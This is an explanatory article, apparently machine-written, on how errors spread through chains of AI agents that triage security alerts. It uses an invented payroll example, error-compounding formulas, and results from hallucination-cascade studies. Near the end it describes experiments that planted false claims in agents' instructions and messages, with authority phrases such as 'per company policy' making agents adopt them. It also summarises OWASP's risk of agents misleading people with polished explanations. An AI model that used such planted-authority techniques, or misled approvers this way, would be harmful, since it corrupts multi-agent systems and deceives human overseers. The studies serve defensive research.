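# Error propagation in chains of AI systems, and trust in AI-generated security recommendations

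## Chained AI systems in security work

In a chain of AI systems, the output of each system becomes the input of the next. Security teams use these chains to handle warnings about possible attacks on their organisation's computers. One system detects unusual activity, others gather information about it, and the last recommends what to do. In many designs, a person then decides whether to follow the recommendation. That person may see little more than the final output, which can be based on an early mistake without showing any sign of it.

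Two bodies of research bear on this problem, one on how errors spread between AI systems and a much older one on how people decide whether to follow a machine's advice.

### Language models, agents and hand-offs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text by predicting one small piece at a time. It can write a fluent account of a computer's records, but it can also produce equally fluent false statements, called hallucinations. An agent is a language model that can take several steps towards a goal and call tools, which are outside functions the model can start, such as a database search or a command on another computer.

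The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes agents similarly. Its guide to threats against agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists planning, memory and tool use as their typical elements. Memory lets an agent carry a statement from one case into another. If an agent stores a wrong fact about an internet address on Monday, it may rely on it again on Thursday.

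A hand-off is the point at which one system passes its output to the next. Systems earlier in the chain are called upstream, and later ones downstream. The output may be a number, a completed form, or a few paragraphs of prose, and the downstream system often works from it without the material it was based on.

Chains also differ in how the order of their steps is decided. OWASP describes a range from sequences hardcoded by programmers to fully conversational arrangements, where the models' reasoning determines the next step. Some designs add a coordinating agent that assigns the work, and these chains can branch or loop. A fixed sequence of systems is the simplest case and already raises most of the difficulties.

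### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. The team works from alerts, which are messages from monitoring tools about activity that might be an attack. Triage means deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which the team can close. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gives the usual argument for automating part of this work, that analysts facing an overwhelming number of alerts can often investigate only a limited number of them.

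Triage can produce a false alarm, which reports danger where there is none, or a false assurance, which reports that something dangerous is safe.

When an alert looks real, the security team may turn to containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine from the network or locking a user's account. Containment also stops any legitimate work the machine was doing, which is one reason teams hesitate before ordering it.

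### An invented example

The following case is invented and is not based on any real company, product or incident. In it, five AI systems work on one alert in a fixed order.

1. A detector watches network traffic. It flags that the payroll server has contacted a rare internet address, one that no other machine in the company uses.
2. A lookup system searches outside records for the address and reports what it belongs to.
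3. A log reader goes through the payroll server's own records. It finds a short connection to the address every hour, along with the name of the program that opened it.
4. A summariser turns these three outputs into one paragraph about the case.
5. A recommender reads the paragraph and proposes an action.

An analyst reads the proposal and the paragraph above it, then decides. The hourly connections alone don't show whether the software is malicious, because update programs contact their makers at regular intervals and much malicious software contacts its operators in the same way. The decision therefore depends heavily on the lookup, which is wrong.

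In the update-server variant, the address belongs to an attacker, but the lookup reports it as a software vendor's update server. The hourly pattern found by the log reader therefore looks like routine updating. The summariser writes that the payroll server has been contacting a vendor for updates, and the recommender gives false assurance by proposing to close the case.

In the criminal-group variant, the address is harmless and belongs to a payment service that the payroll department has just started to use. The lookup wrongly ties it to a criminal group, so the same hourly pattern looks like stolen data being sent out. The summariser describes a probable intrusion, and the recommender proposes isolating the payroll server. Acting on this false alarm could delay everyone's wages.

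The program's name would have helped in both variants. The program is the payroll software when the address belongs to the payment service, and one that nobody in the company installed when the address belongs to the attacker. The log reader recorded the name each time, but the summariser left it out. Each system after the lookup handled its input defensibly, so inspecting the recommender alone would reveal no obvious defect.

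The two mistakes also differ in how they come to light. The payroll department will call within the hour if the analyst isolates its server for no reason, but if the analyst closes the case while an attacker is at work, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and the closed case may even serve as a precedent for closing the next one.

The example assumes that the error survives every hand-off. A real chain might behave better, because a log reader that looked up the program's name could contradict the lookup. It might behave worse, because small error rates can compound over several steps.

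### Where such chains are in use

The research literature of 2026 covers many chains that have been built and tested, but much less about chains in daily use. CORTEX, a system for high-stakes alert triage, resembles the invented example. *I2C-GRPO* (2026) reports that it combines an agent that analyses behaviour, several agents that acquire evidence and an agent that reasons about the results, and that these agents worked on real evidence from production SOCs. CORTEX's developers also released detailed traces of human analysts' investigations. Real evidence makes the test realistic, but it does not establish that any SOC lets the system handle live alerts.

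*I2C-GRPO* addresses a narrower task, the triage of alerts about distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails. It introduces a way to train the triage agent to choose which questions to pursue. The agent makes this choice early in the chain, so if it skips a question, later systems won't have the evidence that question would have produced.

The division of labour in CORTEX is common. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes designs in which some agents collect evidence and others reason about it. Triage then becomes an investigation in several rounds, whereas older tools sorted alerts in a single pass. The paper favours language models partly because they can state a rationale that an analyst can inspect and override. It also cites studies in which an early error spread through the information that agents shared, but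 cautions that those studies used general reasoning and coordination tasks, not security alerts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* describes a more constrained design, in which several coordinated language models query logs and interpret the results. The models have some freedom to select actions, but their pipeline is more tightly defined than that of a fully autonomous agent.

Some of the encouraging results come from very small tests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared a triage agent with a set of fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. Neither produced a false alarm. Recall (the share of real threats caught) was 0.75 for the rules and 1.0 for the agent, and the simulated average time to triage an alert fell from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean that the rules caught three of four threats, so the agent caught only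 one more. The test shows that the prototype runs, but it is far too small to show that the agent would help a working SOC.

*REFINE* (2026) reports that language-model agents applied directly to alert triage still fail to meet operational requirements, because the right answer depends on local and fast-changing knowledge of which machines matter most, what the business is doing, how the team handled similar alerts before and how much risk its analysts accept. In the invented example, the payroll department's use of a new payment service is one such fact, and no outside record of internet addresses would contain it.

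*REFINE* addresses this problem by repeatedly revising the agent while requiring it to catch every high-risk alert, a recall of 1.0, in the set of alerts that guides the revision. Within that limit, the framework tries to widen the range of false alarms that the agent can close on its own. This is a sensible guard against false assurance on familiar cases, but it cannot guarantee the same for new kinds of alerts. When the agent closes a case itself, there is also no analyst at the end of the chain to notice a mistake.

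It is hard to say how many SOCs run true chains of AI systems. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026), a trade-press article, describes AI as "fast becoming a mainstay" in these teams, though they still face a balancing act with it. That description fits a single assistant that answers an analyst's questions as well as it fits a five-step chain.

Chains also find and repair flaws in software. Typically, one system searches the code for a suspected flaw, another constructs an input that triggers it, another writes a patch, and a final system tests whether the patch removes the flaw without breaking the program. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a public contest for such automated systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, and held the final in August 2025. Software repair has an advantage over alert triage because some of its hand-offs can be tested mechanically.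 For example, running the input shows whether it crashes the program, whereas there is no comparable test for a claim that an address belongs to a criminal group.

### OWASP's definition of a cascading failure

In December 2025 OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the risks it considers most critical for agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including technology providers, and a review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The list reflects the judgement of many practitioners but does not measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

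Entry ASI08 is titled "Cascading Failures". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, defines it as what happens when "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents", thereby "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The slide is marked "Release Candidate", so the final text may differ in detail. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), similarly describes false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact".

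Sotiropoulos's example for ASI08 closely resembles the criminal-group variant. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an imminent coordinated attack. Downstream defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and escalate it through automated playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response steps. The resulting shutdowns and network isolation cause an outage, although there is no attacker. The slides contain little explanation of why the downstream agents accept the alert. The text under "How?" is almost identical to the text for a different entry, about attackers who plant false content in an agent's memory, but a detection agent can misread traffic without any such attacker.

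There is less evidence from practice than the launch post's tone suggests. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks on the list "are not theoretical", and they name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. They name none for ASI08 or for ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which covers confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions.

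ASI08's definition is also narrower than the problem of error propagation, the process by which an error in one system's output changes the output of later systems. The error's effect may grow after a step (amplification) or shrink (attenuation), and sometimes a later system removes it altogether. ASI08 covers only cases where harm grows, and it ties that growth to autonomous action. The update-server variant fits this definition badly because the chain proposes doing nothing, a person agrees, and the harm comes from an attacker whom nobody interrupts.

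An earlier OWASP term, "cascading hallucinations", fits that variant better. It refers to inaccurate information that an agent generates and that memory, tool use or exchanges between agents then reinforce. In OWASP's example, an agent misreads an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents then validate the reading and act on it. The case of the nonexistent vendor update server is nearly the same, with an internet address in place of the transaction.

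Three more AI systems and a paragraph of prose separate the lookup from the decision. What happens to the lookup's error as it passes through them, and what could help the analyst notice it before closing the case or cutting off the payroll server?

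## When errors multiply along a chain, and when they do not

The simplest way to predict how often a chain succeeds is to multiply the success rates of its systems. If each of the five systems in the payroll example is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. With ten such systems it is 0.60, and with fourteen it drops below one half.

In general, a chain of n steps that are each right with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ. The formula rests on four premises:

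- Every step has the same probability p of being right.
- Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.
- The chain needs every step, so one wrong output makes the final recommendation wrong.
- No later step repairs an error.

The best-known version of this argument concerns text generated by a single language model. On a slide for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, used e for the probability that any one token (a small piece of text) takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reported that he was still calling such models doomed at a New York University seminar in September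 2025.

Taken at face value, the formula is very pessimistic. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out that with e at 1%, a model has even odds of going wrong within about 70 tokens, which is less than a paragraph. At 0.1% it takes about 700. Miranda accepts the algebra and questions the assumptions that errors are constant, independent and beyond repair. The post proposes testing them against a model with recovery, but reports no results. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

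Read strictly, LeCun's definition of e also counts a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. A model that writes a wrong sum and corrects it in the next sentence has made no error in this sense, so e could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes. Similarly, if 5% of a system's outputs in a security chain contain a mistake, p is 0.95 only if every one of those mistakes would ruin the recommendation.

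Some errors won't make the chain fail, because it may not need every step to be right. Suppose the recommender needs a right answer from only one of the lookup and the log reader. If their errors are independent, at least one of the two is right 99.75% of the time, and the five-system chain succeeds 86% of the time instead of 77%. This assumes the recommender can tell which of two conflicting reports to use. In the invented case, the recommender can't, because the summariser left out the program's name.

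### Steps that recover from a wrong input

A step can sometimes produce a right output from a wrong input, as the log reader could by looking up the program's name. Let r be the probability that a step recovers in this way, and let a(k) be the probability that the output is right after k steps. The next output can be right because the input was right and the step kept it so, or because the input was wrong and the step recovered:

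a(k+1) = p · a(k) + r · (1 − a(k))

With p = 0.95, r = 0.2 and a correct start, accuracy is 0.95 after one step, 0.91 after two and 0.85 after five. It then approaches 0.80, where the 5% of right outputs spoiled at each step and the 20% of wrong ones recovered both equal 4% of all cases. In general, this limit is r / (1 − p + r). When r is zero, the limit is zero and the recurrence reduces to pⁿ.

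The recurrence also applies when an error has already happened. Three systems follow the faulty lookup. The chance of a right output is 20% after the first, 35% after the second and 46% after the third. It would stay at zero if the systems could not recover from a wrong input.

However, assuming a constant r probably overstates its value at the end of the chain. The log reader can consult the server's records, but the recommender has only the summary, so its r may be close to zero.

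A chain sometimes also recovers from an error by luck. A triage recommendation is often a choice between closing a case and escalating it, and with only two options, a second mistake can cancel the first. The analyst then gets the right advice along with a false account of the facts, which may do harm in a later case.

### When a checker helps

A designer can also add a separate system that checks each output before the hand-off. Suppose this checker repairs 80% of the errors it receives but also spoils 2% of the correct outputs. Of every 1,000 outputs, 950 arrive correct and 931 of them stay correct. The other 50 arrive wrong, and the checker repairs 40. Accuracy per step rises from 0.95 to 0.971, and the probability that all five steps succeed is 0.86.

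The break-even point follows from the same count. Write c for the share of errors the checker repairs and s for the share of correct outputs it spoils. Checking raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled outputs:

c · (1 − p) > s · p, and therefore s < c · (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.8, the limit is about 4.2%. A checker that repairs 80% of errors would still make this chain worse if it interfered with 5% of correct outputs.

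The limit falls as the steps become more accurate. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.8%, so adding the checker that spoils 2% lowers the success rate of five steps from 95% to 90%. A team that upgrades the model in its chain but keeps the old checker could lose accuracy this way.

This break-even assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which isn't true in a SOC. If leaving an upstream error in place does ten times as much harm as introducing a new one, the tolerable rate of spoiled outputs also rises tenfold, to about 42%. A team worried mainly about missed attacks may therefore accept a checker that raises many needless objections.

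What the checker compares the output with matters even more. The 0.86 figure assumes that it compares each step's output with that step's input. Such a checker could notice that the summariser dropped the program's name, but it would pass a faithful summary of a false lookup result. A checker that uses the original evidence can also repair errors already in the input. The table keeps the same rates and changes only these assumptions.

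| Assumption, with p = 0.95 | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Each step recovers from 20% of wrong inputs | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Checker compares output with the step's input | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Checker works from the original evidence | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

At five steps, modest recovery and the input-comparing checker look about equally good. By ten steps, modest recovery does better, because errors the checker misses stay in the chain permanently. The last row is optimistic, since it assumes that original evidence exists, the checker can access it, and the checker does not share the blind spots of the system it checks.

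### Error rates that change along the way

These figures all assume that p stays the same throughout the work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* on single models doing a long, very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

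All but the two smallest models in this test got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time.

The decline might have occurred because the growing conversation made the task harder, or because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history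 full of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning than smaller ones.

By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to reason before they answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the history helped the ordinary models. That works for a running total, where the next step needs only the latest number, but an investigation may need a detail from much earlier.

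A downstream system in a chain usually reads another system's output, so a finding about models reading their own answers applies only in part. It applies most directly to an agent that works through many steps itself or keeps its own notes from one case to the next.

The paper also suggests that asking a model to check itself is an unreliable way to catch errors. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn, the Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text then used up the space available for the conversation, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than before. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recalculation. Those errors are an example of the spoiled outputs in the break-even formula.

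Newer models have most clearly changed p. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues had models look up and add a list of numbers in one turn, and searched for the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps. A five-step chain at that rate would fail about once in 2,000 runs.

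The formula behind LeCun's pessimistic argument also implies that small improvements in per-step accuracy, p, are valuable. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error from 69 to 693. However, looking up a number in a supplied dictionary is much easier than deciding who controls an internet address, so we can't use GPT-5's accuracy on the first task to estimate its accuracy on the second.

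### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) achieved a very long error-free run on the Towers of Hanoi with a small, cheap model. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A system that gets 1% of its moves wrong can expect its first mistake after about a hundred moves.

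The system, MAKER, handles each move as a separate task, in which the model receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER generates each move several times and accepts an answer once it has appeared three more times than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. With these rules, MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error.

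Voting changes the arithmetic a great deal. If a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.95 and an answer wins once it leads by k = 3 votes, the vote picks the correct answer with probability 0.99985, so five voted steps would all succeed 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.999 and the same lead, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and a million-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step stays manageable. Voting helps only if p is above one half. Below that, the wrong answer is more likely to win, and adding votes makes that even more likely.

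Voting helped much less on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a majority vote among parallel answers improved accuracy only slightly. In one of their comparisons, each turn contained two additions, which models almost always got wrong when they did not reason first, so there were few correct answers to vote for. Where each turn had a single addition, the more likely explanation is that all the answers came from the same long history and tended to repeat its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each call only the information it needed for one move. In two independent runs over 10,000 sampled steps, their model never got the same step wrong in both.

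That setting is favourable because the strategy came with the task and the correct move depended only on the current position. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In the payroll example, the outside record of the internet address might be wrong, and a lookup system could query it a hundred times and get the same false answer each time.

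### Half-lives, and what METR's figures show

Longer and more varied tasks also test whether the error rate is constant. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability. The length of a task is the time a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter than its 50% horizon.

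Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

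A constant failure rate predicts that the 50% horizon will be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but the measured gap is larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of about 3.9, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

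The pattern persists in a much more capable model. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but the measured 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Both measured horizons are more than ten times as long as those reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

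The gap's exact size is very uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper end of the interval around the 50% horizon is not dependable. A true 50% horizon of 24 hours would widen the gap by raising the predicted 80% horizon to 7.7 hours, while one of 9.6 hours would eliminate it. The intervals are also wide enough that when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, the results shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier intervals.

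If the gap is real, agents may fail mostly at the start. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his constant failure rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. He concluded that the further an agent gets into a task, the less likely it is to fail in any given minute.

Differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length would produce the same gap, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper. In an invented example, half of all tasks have a half-life of 4.5 hours and the other half have a half-life of 125 hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. At 16 hours, the agent completes about 9% of the hard tasks and 92% of the easy ones, which averages 50%. At 3 hours and 6 minutes, it completes 62% and 98%, which averages 80%. These averages match both Mythos figures.

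*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A horizon curve of the shape METR fits is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Mythos, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.19, which is below that threshold.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on an equally demanding task twice as long. If the rate falls during the task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long. If it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

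Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In an older release of the data, the results for five leading models suggested a rising rate. The newer release supported this less strongly, and not at all when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human attempts. Zhao's method also assumes, among other things, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data cannot confirm. Ord's original half-life may therefore still hold within individual tasks, even though it fits the average poorly.

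METR's tasks come mostly from software work by single agents, so the horizons don't transfer to a triage chain, but the effect of mixed difficulty does. For example, a SOC's alerts might be 80% routine, which each step handles with 99% accuracy, and 20% unusual, which each step handles with 79% accuracy. Average accuracy per step is still 95%. Over five steps, the chain succeeds on 82% of all alerts, more than the 77% obtained by multiplying the average accuracies. It succeeds on 95% of the routine alerts but only 31% of the unusual ones. A new kind of attack would probably be in the unusual group, and an analyst who knows only the overall success rate can't tell that the recommendation for such an alert is more likely wrong than right.

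## What happens to a false statement as it passes between AI systems

The formulas above treat each output as either right or wrong. In a real chain, the next system may copy a false statement, correct it, drop it, soften it or draw a new conclusion from it. A new conclusion can contain the error without repeating the original words.

Researchers began by classifying such failures. An early example is MAST, from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST drew on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and distinguished 14 kinds of failure under three headings: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and failures of task verification. The summariser's omission of the program's name in the payroll example would probably count as misalignment between agents. Several studies from 2026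 tried to measure how far an error travelled and whether it grew on the way, which these categories don't show.

### Growth and decline as measured quantities

To measure growth, a researcher needs an error score before and after each hand-off. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, split every answer into single factual claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. The average is a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where higher is worse. With h(i) as the score of the i-th agent's answer and L as the number of agents, two ratios describe the change:

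stepwise factor = h(i) / h(i − 1)

whole-chain factor = h(L) / h(1)

A factor above 1 means amplification and a factor below 1 means attenuation. Multiplying the stepwise factors gives the whole-chain factor.

In the main test, 500 chains answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, and every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. Nobody planted errors in these runs, so the scores reflect the models' own mistakes.

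The average error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains, a factor of 0.837, and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains, a factor of 0.645. The published averages imply a score of about 0.352 for the middle agent, so the factors for the two steps in the longer chains were roughly 0.83 and 0.77.

Some individual claims did get worse. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims across hand-offs and found that the next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% uncorrected, deleted 11.4% and amplified 7.3%. Most of the rest were true claims that the next agent spoiled or needlessly removed. Agents amplified claims more often at the first hand-off (8.9%) than at the second (5.6%).

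Factual accuracy, which the study scored separately, also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, and some of what it leaves out will be true. A single model with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain, 0.352, but better accuracy, 0.815. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same baseline, so small differences deserve little weight.)

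An average score can also fall even though the error that matters remains. Suppose the lookup in the payroll example reports ten facts about the address, and three are false: the owner, the registration date and the country. The summariser keeps five facts, including the false owner, and drops the other two false ones. The share of false facts falls from 30% to 20%, a factor of 0.67, but the analyst still reads that the address belongs to a software vendor.

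The cause of the decline is also in some doubt. The averages for each position match the averages for each model to the last published decimal, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. Later agents may have corrected errors, or LLaMA may score better in any position. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of final model matters a great deal. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped it. In one order that began with LLaMA, however, the final score was higher, which the researchers attribute to rewriting by the later models.

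These conditions favour correction, because a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training. It can't check the current owner of an obscure internet address that way, so the recovery probability r in the earlier recurrence should be much lower for the lookup's error than for most errors in this study.

### From a checkable number to an approved conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain of four agents that analysed company accounts, in which later agents had much less to check against. A researcher agent extracted figures from official filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios, a writer agent turned these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer agent checked the result for internal consistency. Each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's text, without source documents or confidence scores.

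A program planted all the tracked errors directly after the first agent's stage. It altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o served as an AI judge, but it had no access to the right answers and could only look for suspicious claims. The second detector was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

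In the paper's example, the planted error raises Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The table compares this error's path with that of the lookup error in the update-server variant. The detection rates cover all 346 planted figures and don't apply to the payroll case.

| Stage | Boeing example | Payroll example | AI judge | Number matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Costs were $71.2 billion | The address is a vendor's update server | 72.0% | 91.9% |
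| Derived claim | Costs rose by 8.3% | Hourly contact fits an update schedule | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Prose | Supply problems pushed costs up | The payroll server has been contacting a vendor for updates | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Approval | The reviewer passes the analysis | The recommender proposes closing the case | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The biggest loss came at the first hand-off, when a number that anyone could look up became the result of a calculation. After that, a checker has to work backwards to the original figure to find the error. The reviewer made little difference either way.

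The payroll error becomes harder to check for a similar reason. An analyst who sees the lookup's output can query a second registry and compare the answers. If the analyst sees only the claim that hourly contact fits an update schedule, they must first realise that this interpretation depends on who owns the address. The final summary may not include the address.

The two detectors together failed to find 23.7% of the planted figures in the final reports. Singh and Pawar count these as errors that survived undetected, but some may have been absent from the reports, since neither detector can find a number that the writer left out. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks between agents, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still present at the end. So even a chain with no access to the sources lost many of the errors, partly through omission.

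That experiment also tested gates at the hand-offs, which compared the numbers in each message with the correct values and attached a correction for the next agent. The share of planted errors that a gate failed to flag, which Singh and Pawar call the escape probability, was 24.6% at the first hand-off, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. They take this rise as evidence that an error embedded in prose is almost irreversible.

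These rates probably exaggerate the rise. All three gates ran with corrections switched on, which removed many errors before they reached the later gates. About 70% of the planted figures were still present in the analyst's output and about 25% in the writer's, but the published rates appear to use all 346 as the denominator at every gate. If the gates flagged only figures that were still present, the escape probabilities were closer to 22%, 26% and 57%. The prose stage is still the hardest to check, but the second boundary looks hardly worse than the first.

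The three gates also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6% of the errors would have passed all three (the product of the published escape probabilities), but 23.1% did. The first gate alone flagged 75.4% of the errors, and adding the other two raised the total to only 76.9%.

With the gates in place, 16.2% of the planted figures remained in the final reports, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. The paper attributes this difference to timing, but it also reflects whether errors were corrected or only flagged, because no agent was left to fix what the final check found. A final check that returned the report for revision might have done much better. The gates also had access to the correct figures, which a security team lacks. Even so, in 87 of 266 interventions the next agent dropped the wrong figure without inserting the correct one.

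How well the results carry over to natural errors depends partly on how plausible those errors are. When Singh and Pawar tried several AI judges on the first agent's output, the judges found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. Company computers routinely contact vendors' update servers, so an AI judge would have little reason to question such contact.

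### How repetition produces false consensus

A false statement can also gain influence when several systems repeat it unchanged. Xie and colleagues say that an agent has adopted a false claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted it. The system has reached false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

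In their model, β is the probability that one message carrying the claim leads its reader to adopt it. If m upstream agents have adopted the claim, the probability that the reader does so in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

With β at 0.5, the formula gives 50% for one source, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. It treats every repetition as an independent attempt, even if all three agents copied the same original. In the payroll chain, the summariser receives the lookup's statement that the address belongs to a vendor and the log reader's statement that the traffic resembles updates. These look like two findings that support each other, but if the log reader relied on the lookup, they are only one piece of evidence.

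The model also includes a probability δ that an agent drops the claim again. A small error tends to grow at first if

β · ρ > δ

where ρ (the spectral radius of the network of messages) reflects how strongly the agents feed each other's outputs back. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. For a strictly one-way chain it is 0, so the condition can never signal growth there, although the error can still reach the last system. Xie and colleagues themselves describe the associated risk score as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

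The researchers tested six frameworks, which are ready-made software packages for connecting agents. They planted an error, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error. Some of these arrangements included a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

However, standing instructions carry unusual authority. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims in ordinary messages, plainly worded ones usually didn't reach the final result. On general-knowledge questions in the LangChain framework, the success rate was 3.3%, but it rose to 95.0% when they added phrases such as "per company policy". The high figures therefore apply mainly to errors that appear authoritative. A lookup error that nobody planted may well appear authoritative too, because later systems tend to receive a tool's output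 as fact, but the experiment didn't test that case.

The spread of an error also depended on where it entered the system. In LangGraph, where a coordinating agent directs several workers, an error planted at the coordinator reached the whole system in every run, while one planted at a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. Other things being equal, a mistake by the coordinator in a SOC with this design is a greater risk than the same mistake by one of its lookup agents.

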